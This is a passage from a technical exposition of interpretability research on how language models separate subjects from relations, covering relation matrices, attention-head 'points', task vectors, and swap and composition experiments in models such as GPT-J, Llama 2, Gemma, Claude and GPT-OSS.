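By the middle layers, the vector at "Japan" contains many facts about Japan, including its capital and currency. Adding a fixed vector can't remove the irrelevant facts, because it would have to subtract "yen" from Japan but "euro" from France. Multiplying by a fixed matrix can remove them. Suppose the first number in a country's vector encodes its capital and the second its currency, so that Japan is (5,7) and France is (2,3). A matrix with the rows (1,0) and (0,0) keeps the capital and deletes the currency for every country, turning Japan into (5,0) and France into (2,0).

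Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how well W_r s + b_r can replace everything a model does between the subject and the answer. They took s from an intermediate layer at the subject's last token, and o from the last layer at the position where the model predicts the answer. For each relation they found W and b as follows:

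1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the relation, with seven other examples in front.
2. Work out how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. These rates of change form the matrix W.
3. Choose b so that Ws + b equals the model's actual o for this subject.
4. Repeat this for eight subjects and average the results. Then multiply W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J), because the averaged matrix underestimates how strongly o responds.

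This procedure takes W from the model itself instead of training a probe, so there is less risk that W learns the facts on its own. Hernandez and colleagues then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same first token as the full model. They also ran it backwards. GPT-J predicts that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, and W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet) is the change to his vector that should make the model answer "guitar". (They used an approximate inverse, because the exact one amplifies noise.)

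They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model already gets right. In GPT-J, the formula agreed with the model 59% of the time on average, and 81% of the edits succeeded. The results varied a great deal between relations, though hardly at all between wordings of the same relation, as the ranges in this table show:

| Relation | Formula agrees with GPT-J | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
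| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Sport of a professional player | 78–81% | 90% |
| Occupation of a person | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answer more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many names of people and companies for a model to encode them linearly at a single layer. They count 48% of the relations as having a linear formula that works for most subjects.

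Hernandez and colleagues also tried pure addition, o = s + b, which was less faithful than the matrix for every category of relation. This is compatible with the results on capitals in GPT2-Medium, because Merullo and colleagues added their vector late in the model, at a position where the state already decoded to the country. Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's own token, so W may also be translating the subject into the form that the last position uses.

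Some of their results support keeping the subject separate from the relation. A matrix calculated from few-shot prompts worked about as well on subject vectors from text containing only the subject, so the subject's vector doesn't need to contain the relation already. In another test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time, while applying the relation's matrix to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

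W summarizes what many non-linear layers do, and the model's weights needn't contain such a matrix. The model could represent "capital of" as a vector in the residual stream, and later layers could respond to that vector by transforming countries as the matrix does. The output would still not be additive. In the example above, switching the relation from capital to currency changes Japan's (5,0) to (0,7), a difference of (−5,7), but changes France's (2,0) to (0,3), a difference of (−2,3). Multiplying by a relation-specific matrix therefore produces an interaction between subject and relation that the additive formula leaves out.

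### Adding up points for answers

In the points example from the first section, every answer related to Japan gets one point for "Japan", and every currency gets one point for "currency of".

| Answer | Points from Japan | Points from currency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| yen | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| euro | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Yen" wins although neither column singles it out. If the relation changes to "capital of", the Japan column stays the same, but the relation column gives one point each to Tokyo and Paris, so Tokyo wins with two points. A model that works like this can answer for a new pairing of subject and relation by adding two columns it already has.

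In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a mechanism of this kind in Pythia-2.8b. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a sum over tokens, and the step from the residual stream to the answer scores is almost linear, so they could calculate how much each head adds to each answer's score and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens or the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens added more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the relation's tokens did, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

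Subject heads raise the scores of facts about the subject even when the question is about something else. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as countries, and the subject has little effect on which ones. Feed-forward networks at the last token have much the same effect. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, as expected if their output doesn't depend on the subject.

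The final rankings also look as if they came from a points system. When the prompt asked for the country of the Eiffel Tower, France ranked first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is the right kind of answer for the wrong subject, like "euro" in the table, and Paris is the wrong kind of answer for the right subject, like "Tokyo". The pattern is weaker for some other prompts. When the prompt asked for the capital of England, "London" ranked first, but the highest of the other capitals checked, Kuala Lumpur, ranked only 36th.

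Mixed heads fit the scheme less well. The points they take from the relation's tokens often favour the right answer over other answers of the same kind, because information about the subject has already moved to those tokens. Some subject heads also pay more or less attention to the subject depending on the relation. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Chughtai and colleagues don't try to measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they describe the boundary around mixed heads as fuzzy. They also name the relation in words in their prompts instead of showing demonstrations.

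Adding points and adding a relation vector are more alike than they seem. To score an answer, a model multiplies its final vector by that answer's own vector u and sums the products. For the final vector s + v_r, this gives

u·(s + v_r) = u·s + u·v_r

The first term is the points from the subject, and the second is the points from the relation. A model that adds the relation vector and then goes straight to scoring is therefore using a points system. This may explain why Vienna came out as the capital of Armenia. The relation vector gives Vienna the same number of points for every subject, and if GPT2-Medium only weakly associates Armenia with Yerevan, the subject gives Yerevan too few points to put it ahead.

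### A theory of how training produces addition

Bu and colleagues proved that training can lead a simplified transformer with one attention layer to solve few-shot tasks by vector addition. In their artificial data, each task k has a direction a_k for the task and a direction b_k along which its subjects differ. All these directions are at right angles. A subject's vector contains 0.1a_k ± b_k, and its answer's vector is a_k ± b_k with the same sign. The data also includes some random noise. Adding a_k to the subject's vector gives 1.1a_k ± b_k, which is very close to the answer's vector.

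One of their examples concerns China, whose national symbol is the panda and whose national flower is the peony. If a_1 and b_1 belong to the symbol task and a_2 and b_2 to the flower task, China's vector is 0.1a_1 + b_1 + 0.1a_2 + b_2. Suppose the demonstrations are about symbols and the model adds a_1. If every direction has length one, the scores are:

| Answer | Its vector | Points from China | Points from a_1 | Total |
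|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | a_1 + b_1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| peony | a_2 + b_2 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| another country's symbol | a_1 − b_1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| another country's flower | a_2 − b_2 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

This is the same ranking as yen, Tokyo, euro and Paris, except that the two middle answers no longer tie.

In the theory, a model trained on question-and-answer sentences in which one token expresses the task learns to extract a_k from demonstrations, and its error on few-shot prompts can become arbitrarily small. But a model trained only on word-label pairs memorises the features of individual subjects and fails to learn the task direction. Bu and colleagues also prove that a model trained on questions and answers can handle new tasks whose vectors are weighted sums of the learned ones, with no negative weights.

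This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Subject and answer share the component b_k by construction, which guarantees that addition gives the right answer, and each task distinguishes only two kinds of subject, +b_k and −b_k. The proof explains how training could find addition in data that permit it, but does not establish that facts in ordinary text have this structure. As evidence that some do, Bu and colleagues plot vectors from GPT2-Medium for countries and their capitals, which approximately satisfy subject + task vector = answer. They limit their claims to some factual tasks with single-token answers.

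### Why addition fails for copying and antonyms

A points system can check whether two conditions both hold. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. Give it one point if it is divisible by 2 and one if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5, and the total is positive only if both are true. "Yen" wins in the same way, by fitting both Japan and currency. But some pairs of relations don't have this form. Take the words "hot" and "cold", and the relations "copy the word" and "give its antonym":

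| | copy | antonym |
|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | cold |
| cold | cold | hot |

Let D be the score of "hot" minus the score of "cold". The model answers "hot" when D is positive and "cold" when D is negative. If the subject and the relation contribute to D separately, then D = a_s + b_r, and the four correct answers require:

- hot with copy: a_hot + b_copy > 0
- cold with antonym: a_cold + b_antonym > 0
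- cold with copy: a_cold + b_copy < 0
- hot with antonym: a_hot + b_antonym < 0

The two pairings that should give "hot" add up to a_hot + a_cold + b_copy + b_antonym, which must be positive, but the two that should give "cold" add up to the same total, which must be negative. Both can't be true, so a model that only adds must get at least one of the four pairings wrong, however many heads contribute to the sum.

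The same problem arises wherever two relations swap the same two answers. For example, the first letter of "a, b" is the last letter of "b, a". In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 7B was accurate enough on both letter tasks that it must often get all four answers right for a list and its reversal. It therefore can't be relying only on fixed points from the list and the relation.

One non-linear layer can solve the problem. Let x be 1 for "hot" and −1 for "cold", and let k be 1 for copying and −1 for antonyms. The residual stream holds x and k as separate numbers. A feed-forward network with two units computes max(0, x + k) and max(0, −x − k), and D is the sum of their outputs minus 1.

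| Pairing | (x, k) | x + k | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, copy | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | hot |
| cold, copy | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | cold |
| hot, antonym | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | cold |
| cold, antonym | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 | hot |

The subject and the relation are perfectly separate before this layer, where the four states form a parallelogram, but the scores after it depend on which subject is paired with which relation. The proof therefore rules out a model that only adds, but not one that stores the two parts separately and combines them in later layers. Attention can also combine them, for instance if the relation determines whether a head reads the first or the last letter of a list.

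The result of a recombination test can thus depend on the layer. Suppose an experimenter builds the state for "cold" with antonym from the other three states. Before the feed-forward network, the calculation is (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which is correct, and the model answers "hot". The same calculation with the values of D gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, and the model answers "cold". A failed test in a late layer is therefore weak evidence about how the model stores the parts in earlier layers. The Markov chain results of Yan and colleagues are consistent with this, since the interaction there appeared only after the first layer.

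### When one task vector is not enough

A non-linear layer can only combine the information it receives, and a single vector may not carry enough information about the relation. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyses this limit using matrix rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix's outputs. The matrix that turned Japan into (5,0) and France into (2,0) has rank one, because all its outputs lie on a single line. A matrix that leaves both numbers unchanged has rank two.

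The analysis uses simplified transformers with linear attention, which have to learn a mapping from the pairs of numbers in the prompt. Such a model estimates the mapping by multiplying each demonstration's output y by its input x and summing over the demonstrations. A task vector in a prompt without demonstrations acts as one blended demonstration, with an input x_tv and an output y_tv. The prediction for a query q is then

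y_tv (x_tv · q)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the prediction is a multiple of y_tv for every query. The mapping therefore has rank one.

Let "hot" be (1,0) and "cold" be (0,1). An antonym task has to turn each into the other. These two outputs don't lie on one line through zero, so the task needs a rank-two map, which one blended demonstration can't provide. If "cold" were (−1,0) instead, a rank-one map would be enough, because multiplying by −1 turns each word into the other. The difficulty of a task therefore depends on both the relation and how the model encodes the words.

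The paper constructs a series of bijection tasks, in which every input has its own output and vice versa, that no rank-one predictor can solve. Task vectors also failed on these tasks in real language models. Injecting several vectors into few-shot prompts consistently improved results across a range of tasks. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that the arrow after each input in the simplified transformer holds a differently weighted mixture of the demonstrations, so copying only the last arrow's state omits the other mixtures.

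A single task vector was enough for LLaMA 13B to name most capitals correctly, although the rank-one argument, taken literally, would rule this out because the vectors of different capitals don't all lie on one line. The argument probably doesn't fully apply to LLaMA because the simplified transformer must learn its whole mapping from the prompt, whereas LLaMA's weights already store the capitals and a signal is enough to retrieve them. The rank-one limit should matter most for mappings that aren't already stored in a model's weights.

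A task can also need several vectors because it has several steps or parts. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2025) found that complex tasks rely on multiple vectors, each specific to a subtask. For such tasks, a researcher could not move "the relation" from one prompt to another as a single vector.

### Intermediate steps and direct answers

Some relations are chains of simpler ones. To give the Spanish antonym of a word, a model could first find the English antonym and then translate it, or it could go straight from the word to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, compared these possibilities on 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations of the whole task and none of the separate steps.

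A model that can do both steps separately can still fail to combine them. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on between 20% and 100% of the examples where it could do each step separately, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it didn't improve between 70 and 405 billion. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed on 18% of such examples.

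Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the residual stream after each layer, as Merullo and colleagues had done, to see how the model reaches its correct answers. In the Spanish antonym task, the English antonym clearly appeared before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. About 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate step or almost none. Whether the trace appeared was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks).

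How well simple addition works for a task helps predict which route the model takes. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one constant vector that, when added to an input's embedding (its vector before the first layer), approximates the vector the model uses to score answers. The better this worked on new examples, the weaker the trace of an intermediate step. The relationship was strong (r² = 0.65) but rests on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. Four other models showed a similar relationship.

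The fit can be good even if the model has no "birth year of the director" vector in the sense of Merullo and colleagues, because the measure uses only the first token of each answer. The first tokens of twentieth-century years may be so similar that one vector leads roughly to all of them. Since decoding can also miss an intermediate result that the model stores in another form, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoding method and intervened on the intermediate results directly, with consistent findings. If a model goes straight from the film to the year, its internal state contains no representation of the director for an experimenter to replace.

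## Can the subject be swapped while the relation stays the same?

If a model's state contains the subject separately from the relation, an experimenter should be able to replace either one without changing the other. Hendel and colleagues' gerund experiment replaced the relation. The vector changed what the model did to a verb, but not which verb it used. A double test makes both kinds of swap in the same model and counts a swap as a success only if it changes the intended part of the answer and nothing else.

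Suppose a model is about to answer "Paris" to a prompt about the capital of France. The experimenter patches in part of the state from a second run, where the prompt was about the currency of Japan. The answer shows what the patch changed:

| Answer after the patch | What changed |
|---|---|
| Paris | nothing |
| Tokyo | the subject |
| euro | the relation |
| yen | both, or the patch contained the finished answer |

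The last row shows the main problem for swap experiments. By the late layers, the second run has already computed "yen", and copying a finished answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The problem gets worse if both prompts ask for the same relation. If the second prompt had asked for the capital of Japan, its finished answer would have been "Tokyo", which is also what a successful subject swap produces. When the prompts differ in both subject and relation, neither run would have given "Tokyo" or "euro" by itself, so a patch that produces one of them can't simply have copied the other run's answer.

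### Swapping a word's meaning or its language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this kind of test on word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt contained five translated words and then a word to translate. The subject is the word's meaning, and the relation depends mostly on the target language. In a typical pair of prompts, the first had French-to-Chinese demonstrations and the Chinese word for "lemon" as its correct answer, and the second had German-to-Italian demonstrations and the Italian word for "book" as its correct answer.

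They copied the residual stream at the last token from the Italian run into the Chinese run, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. The favoured answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Favoured answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the relation |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | both, or a finished answer |

The middle row is a successful relation swap. Neither run would have produced "limone" without the patch, so the patch must have supplied the language while the meaning came from the Chinese prompt. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the last token gets the output language first, possibly as a function vector, and starts getting the meaning only at about layer 16. The last row is as ambiguous as the "yen" example above.

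To swap the meaning, they patched a different position. They ran the German-to-Italian prompt only as far as the word for "book" and copied the states at that word over the states at "lemon" in the Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer up to the last. When the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, the model tended to answer with the Chinese for "book". Starting later had little effect, because information about the original word had already reached the last token.

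A patch that starts at layer 0 is almost the same as typing another word into the prompt, so its success is unsurprising. A patch that starts at layer 15 is more informative. The "book" states came from a run in which every demonstration ended in Italian, yet the model answered in Chinese, so whatever those states contained about Italian didn't determine the language of the answer.

In Llama 2, either the meaning or the language can therefore be swapped while the other stays the same, but the two swaps took place at different tokens. Between layers 12 and 16, the two are separate because the language is at the last token and the meaning is at the query word. From layer 17 on, both are at the last token, and these swaps don't show whether either can still be changed without the other.

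Translation is also an easy case. After the relation swap, the model translated from French into Italian, which no demonstration in either prompt had done. The patch had moved something like "answer in Italian" rather than "translate German into Italian", which is closer to a kind of answer than to a mapping. The word for "lemon" also has the same meaning in Chinese and Italian, whereas changing "capital of" to "currency of" requires a different fact about the country.

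### Averaging a meaning over several languages

The swaps leave open whether a word's meaning has the same representation in every language. Llama 2 might represent "book" in a specifically German form, and have a separate way of getting from German to each target language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same meaning from five prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If k_i is the part that comes from the languages of prompt i, the additive formula gives this average:

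m + c_s + (the average of k_i) + (the average of e_(s,i))

Averaging the states from five prompts keeps the meaning part c_s at full strength and shrinks each prompt's language part to a fifth. The average made the right Chinese word more probable than the states from a single prompt did. This is evidence against most of the meaning being in the interaction terms e_(s,i), because the average would then mix five language-specific forms and should work badly.

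Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages produced no such gain, so the improvement doesn't come only from averaging more states. Dumas and colleagues compare combining languages to a majority vote. For example, the Spanish word "gato" can mean a cat or a car jack, and combining it with the German "Katze" would favour the "cat" meaning.

This result is slightly weakened because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so part of the gain may come from the Chinese word itself. A second experiment avoids this problem. Dumas and colleagues put averaged states into a prompt whose examples paired words with their definitions, and had the model write a definition. When the definitions were in English, none of the averaged states came from English prompts. The model's definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those it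 wrote when asked directly, or more similar. Averaging over languages helped slightly.

Some of these states came from translation prompts, so the relation changed after the experimenters recorded them. Those states can't have contained a finished definition, because nobody had asked for one.

Averaging also improved translation in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. But the words tested were simple, and Dumas and colleagues say that meaning and language might still be entangled in subtler ways. They also note that Fierro and colleagues, studying how multilingual models recall facts, found the opposite order, with the subject matter reaching the last token before the language, so the relation doesn't always come before the subject.

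### Swapping a country that the prompt never names

The Gemma-2-27B experiments in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* are closer to the France and Japan example because their relations involve different facts. The patch described in the first section went from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into one about cities and capitals. For a Canadian university, the answer to the first prompt was "1". If the patch had copied that answer, it would have promoted a number, but it promoted "Ottawa".

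The patch consisted of the outputs of heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, at the last token. With the patch, the new country's capital was the model's top answer in more than 40% of trials and among its top ten in at least 73%. The ranks matter because a patch can make the original answer less probable without promoting the intended one. The outputs of these two heads were also similar across prompts involving the same country, whatever kind of place the prompt started from and whatever kind of answer it asked for.

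For the reverse swap, the experimenters patched between prompts that differed only in the kind of answer. Most of the heads they identified were in deeper layers. These heads gave similar outputs even when the answers in the prompt were shuffled, so that the demonstrations showed only that the answer should be a capital or a code. They therefore seem to represent the kind of answer rather than the mapping from a city to its country's capital. The evidence for the country swap is better, because the main text gives no success rate for the reverse swap that can be compared with the 40%.

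The country swap also works better with more demonstrations. With 20, the new capital ranked in the top ten in about 73% of trials. With two, it ranked around 1,000th or worse in 30% of trials. But even with very few demonstrations, the heads' outputs differed noticeably by country. The model seems to represent the country before it has seen enough demonstrations to determine what to do with it.

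Gemma-2-2B, which was much less accurate on these puzzles, had only a weak and noisy version of the same mechanism. The larger model showed similar signs of it on puzzles where the unnamed link was a company, such as going from a product to the company's founder.

"The country" could mean two things in these results. The heads might output a representation of Canada, from which later layers retrieve the capital. Or they might work like the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, and raise the scores of Ottawa, "1" and other answers connected with Canada, while the deeper heads raise the scores of capitals. Both would make "Ottawa" the top answer, and in both the subject's contribution doesn't depend on the relation. But in the second case, the swapped part is a set of possible answers, not a representation of the country.

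### Swapping France for China in Claude

The swaps so far used states from a second prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic instead computed one vector for each word in the vocabulary and used it in every prompt. They measured how a small change in a layer's state affects the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 ordinary texts. Moving the state along the resulting vector for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "France" at some point. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of calculation, but for one relation at a time.

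To swap France for China, the researchers split the state into amounts of the two vectors and a remainder at right angles to both:

h = a v_France + b v_China + rest

They then exchanged the amounts:

h_new = b v_France + a v_China + rest

They made this swap at every token, across a band of intermediate layers. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the four answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia (for the continent) and yuan (for the currency).

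France and China are a favourable example. The researchers tested 16 relations, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per relation, for a total of 192 trials. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original subject's vector was only weakly present in the state, so there was little to exchange.

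Each prompt stated the relation in words rather than through few-shot examples, and those words stayed in the prompt during the swap, so the experiment can't show how a model represents a relation it has inferred from demonstrations. It does provide good evidence about the subject. Under the additive formula, France contributes the same c_s whatever the relation, and the same two vectors, computed without reference to any of the relations, redirected answers about capitals, languages, continents and currencies.

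One of the paper's examples resembles the reverse swap. The model was given a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a report that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" vectors reversed its decision. But the last choice was always A, so switching always meant answering B, and the vectors might have made one letter more likely rather than changed the rule.

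### Does the China vector already contain "Beijing"?

The finished-answer problem also arises here in a different form. The vectors come from their effects on the model's output, so the China vector might include a little of the vector for "Beijing". The researchers examined this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8". When they swapped the vectors for "spider" and "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

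If the ant vector worked only because it contained some "6", swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The researchers tried both swaps at different ranges of layers. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier. So at some layers the model's answer still depends on the animal, which the model hasn't yet used to find the number of legs.

Using the same vector with several relations is a further but less decisive check. A vector that contained only "Beijing" would fail because it would give the wrong answer to a question about currency. But a vector that contained some "Beijing", some "yuan" and some "Asia" would pass, for the same reason as the bundle of Canadian answers in Gemma. The comparison of layers is better at ruling out such a mixture because it doesn't depend on how many answers the vector might contain.

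The researchers also tested how much of the model's representation of an intermediate concept affects the answer. They averaged states from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then split the average into a part made of at most 25 word vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the word vectors in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

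Hu and colleagues found that words' representations shift in substantially different ways when their context changes, which suggests a sizeable interaction term. But if most of a concept's variance has little effect on the answer, some of that interaction may have little effect on it too. Only testing the model's answers can show whether this is so.

The model may have other representations of the subject even when a swap succeeds. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The model could also answer simple factual questions after the researchers removed the strongest word vectors from its state. Swapping the France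 vector can therefore change the answer to "the capital of France is" even though the model may be able to find Paris without that vector.

### Editing one symbol at a time in GPT-OSS

Each of these experiments changed a single subject. A prompt can also contain several things in different positions, and the model then has to track which is where. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called DISCOVER to separate an element, called a filler, from its position, called a role. In "the spy helped the poet", the word "spy" is a filler and "subject of the sentence" is its role.

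Adding the vectors for fillers and roles wouldn't work here, because "the poet helped the spy" contains the same fillers and the same roles and would get the same sum. DISCOVER instead multiplies every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector, and then adds up the results for all the pairs. Suppose "spy" is (1,2), "poet" is (3,1), the subject role is (1,0) and the object role is (0,1):

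| | subject | object |
|---|---|---|
| spy | (1,0,2,0) | (0,1,0,2) |
| poet | (3,0,1,0) | (0,3,0,1) |

"The spy helped the poet" is (1,0,2,0) + (0,3,0,1) = (1,3,2,1), while "the poet helped the spy" is (3,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,2) = (3,1,1,2). (The verb would add a third term.) The full formula also applies a matrix W and a constant vector b:

h ≈ W (Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is a filler, r_i is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication in the table.

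McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in these steps:

1. Give the model prompts from one of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code or English grammar. Every prompt includes at least one solved example.
2. Assign a role to each word or symbol, such as "adjective describing the object".
3. For each layer, find the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that best reproduce the model's own states.
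4. Replace the model's states for the whole query, at every layer, with the formula's output, and see whether it still answers correctly.
5. Go back to the model's own states, subtract the term for one filler-role pair, add the term for another, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

In the fourth step, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. For the fifth step, McCoy and colleagues designed 31 kinds of edit and made 100 of each, with an average success rate of 90.3%.

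The Python task contains a double test. The prompt defines two functions, "change" and "alter", and two lists, x and y, and then applies one function to one list. In one example, "change" puts a Q at the front of a list, "alter" reverses it, x is U, C and y is S, M, V:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| change | Q, U, C | Q, S, M, V |
| alter | C, U | V, M, S |

If the prompt asks for change(y), editing the function should produce V, M, S, and editing the list should produce Q, U, C. Function edits succeeded 95% of the time and list edits 96%. In the hypothesis, the list is the subject and the function is the relation, so these edits changed each without the other. But the prompt defines both functions, so the function edit replaces a name that the model can then look up, rather than a rule it has worked out from demonstrations.

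Replacing a filler is also fairly close to changing a word in the prompt. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the states at the word's own token, filler edits worked almost as well as when they also edited the later tokens. Changing a role is more demanding because, to turn "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into "the polite economists stopped the tourists", the edit must keep "polite" but change which noun it describes. Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98% of the time in a task that converts sentences to the present tense. Role edits succeeded substantially less often when the later tokens were left unedited, so information about structure is spread over more of the prompt than information about individual words.

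The arithmetic edits can't work by inserting a finished answer. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. The edit for replacing 3 with 8 is the same whether the other factor is −4 or −7, but the answer should fall by 20 in the first case and by 35 in the second. The edit can't contain the right change for both cases, so the model has to do the multiplication itself.

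Another possibility is that the role edits change only a word's position, such as "fifth word", and not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues found that edits that respected sentence structure almost always succeeded, while edits that respected only word order usually failed. However, some word-order edits in sentences with relative clauses succeeded 38% to 53% of the time.

### Parts that combine by multiplication

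These results support separate parts but not the simple additive formula. In the table of spies and poets, changing the role from subject to object adds (−1,1,−2,2) to "spy" and (−3,3,−1,1) to "poet". These changes differ, so filler and role interact, and a parallelogram estimate of the fourth cell from the other three would be wrong. But the filler and role vectors still determine all four cells. For a fixed role, the multiplication amounts to applying a matrix to the filler, as in Hernandez and colleagues' formula for relations.

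Multiplication keeps several subject-relation pairs apart in one vector, but a few-shot query usually contains only one pair, so it might not need multiplication. McCoy and colleagues' formula also includes plain addition as a special case, so its success doesn't show that GPT-OSS multiplies where addition would be enough.

With enough freedom, the method could learn a separate vector for each pair, such as "spy as subject", without finding any common parts. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some filler-role pairs while fitting the formula, then tested it on examples that contained them. In their experiments on small networks that copy lists, for instance, the letter C never appeared in third place during fitting. If the formula hadn't learned how letters combine with positions, it could do no better than chance at matching the withheld letters to the remaining places. Three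 letters can be arranged in six ways, so chance accuracy would be one in six.

When several pairs were new to it, the formula did substantially better than guessing on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all but arithmetic. This is close to the recombination test from the first section, because the formula builds states for pairs it has not seen and the model has to answer from them. But the new pairs combine words and positions within a query, and the task stays the same.

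## Can parts of known tasks be added to make a new one?

A stricter test than these swaps is to add and subtract vectors for tasks the model has seen in demonstrations, then check whether the result makes the model do a task that no demonstration showed.

### Picking an item and transforming it

Todd and colleagues ran this test on tasks about lists. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", four of these tasks have the following answers:

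| | copy the item | name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| first item | Italy | Rome |
| last item | France | Paris |

One part of each task picks an item, and the other part transforms it. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors (the summed average outputs of a few attention heads) for three of the tasks and estimated the fourth:

Last-Capital = First-Capital + Last-Copy − First-Copy

The arithmetic is the same as for France and Japan in the first section. If every vector is the sum of a shared part, a position part and a transformation part, then "first" and "copy" cancel, while "last" and "capital" remain. They tested the composed vector in GPT-J on prompts with a list but no demonstrations, and did the same for seven other transformations:

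| Transformation of the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
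| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, although the difference for plurals is within the margin of error. On three tasks it even beat ten demonstrations.

The failures are partly due to weak vectors. Six of these transformations also appeared in the single-word tests of function vectors, where naming a capital and capitalising had the strongest vectors. Only those two of the six gave sums that worked more than half the time. A sum that includes a weak vector can fail even if the parts are separate, so the low scores for plurals and the past tense are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. English to French is the clearest failure, because the composed vector scored less than half as high as the extracted vector.

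Even when the composed vector works, it can differ from the extracted one in ways that affect accuracy. For country to capital, the composed vector scored 60% and the extracted one 15%, but they would have scored the same if the parts added up exactly. GPT-J rarely gets this task right even with ten demonstrations, so the vector extracted from those prompts may hold only a weak version of it. The later layers can evidently use the combined parts, but GPT-J doesn't seem to combine them this way when it processes demonstrations of the whole task. If it did, the extracted vector would work just as well.

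The table also omits results for each vector on its own. France is the last item in the list and so the closest to the answer, which means a vector that only meant "name a capital" might often produce "Paris". If the First-Capital vector alone did that on half the lists, the other two vectors would have contributed little to the 60%.

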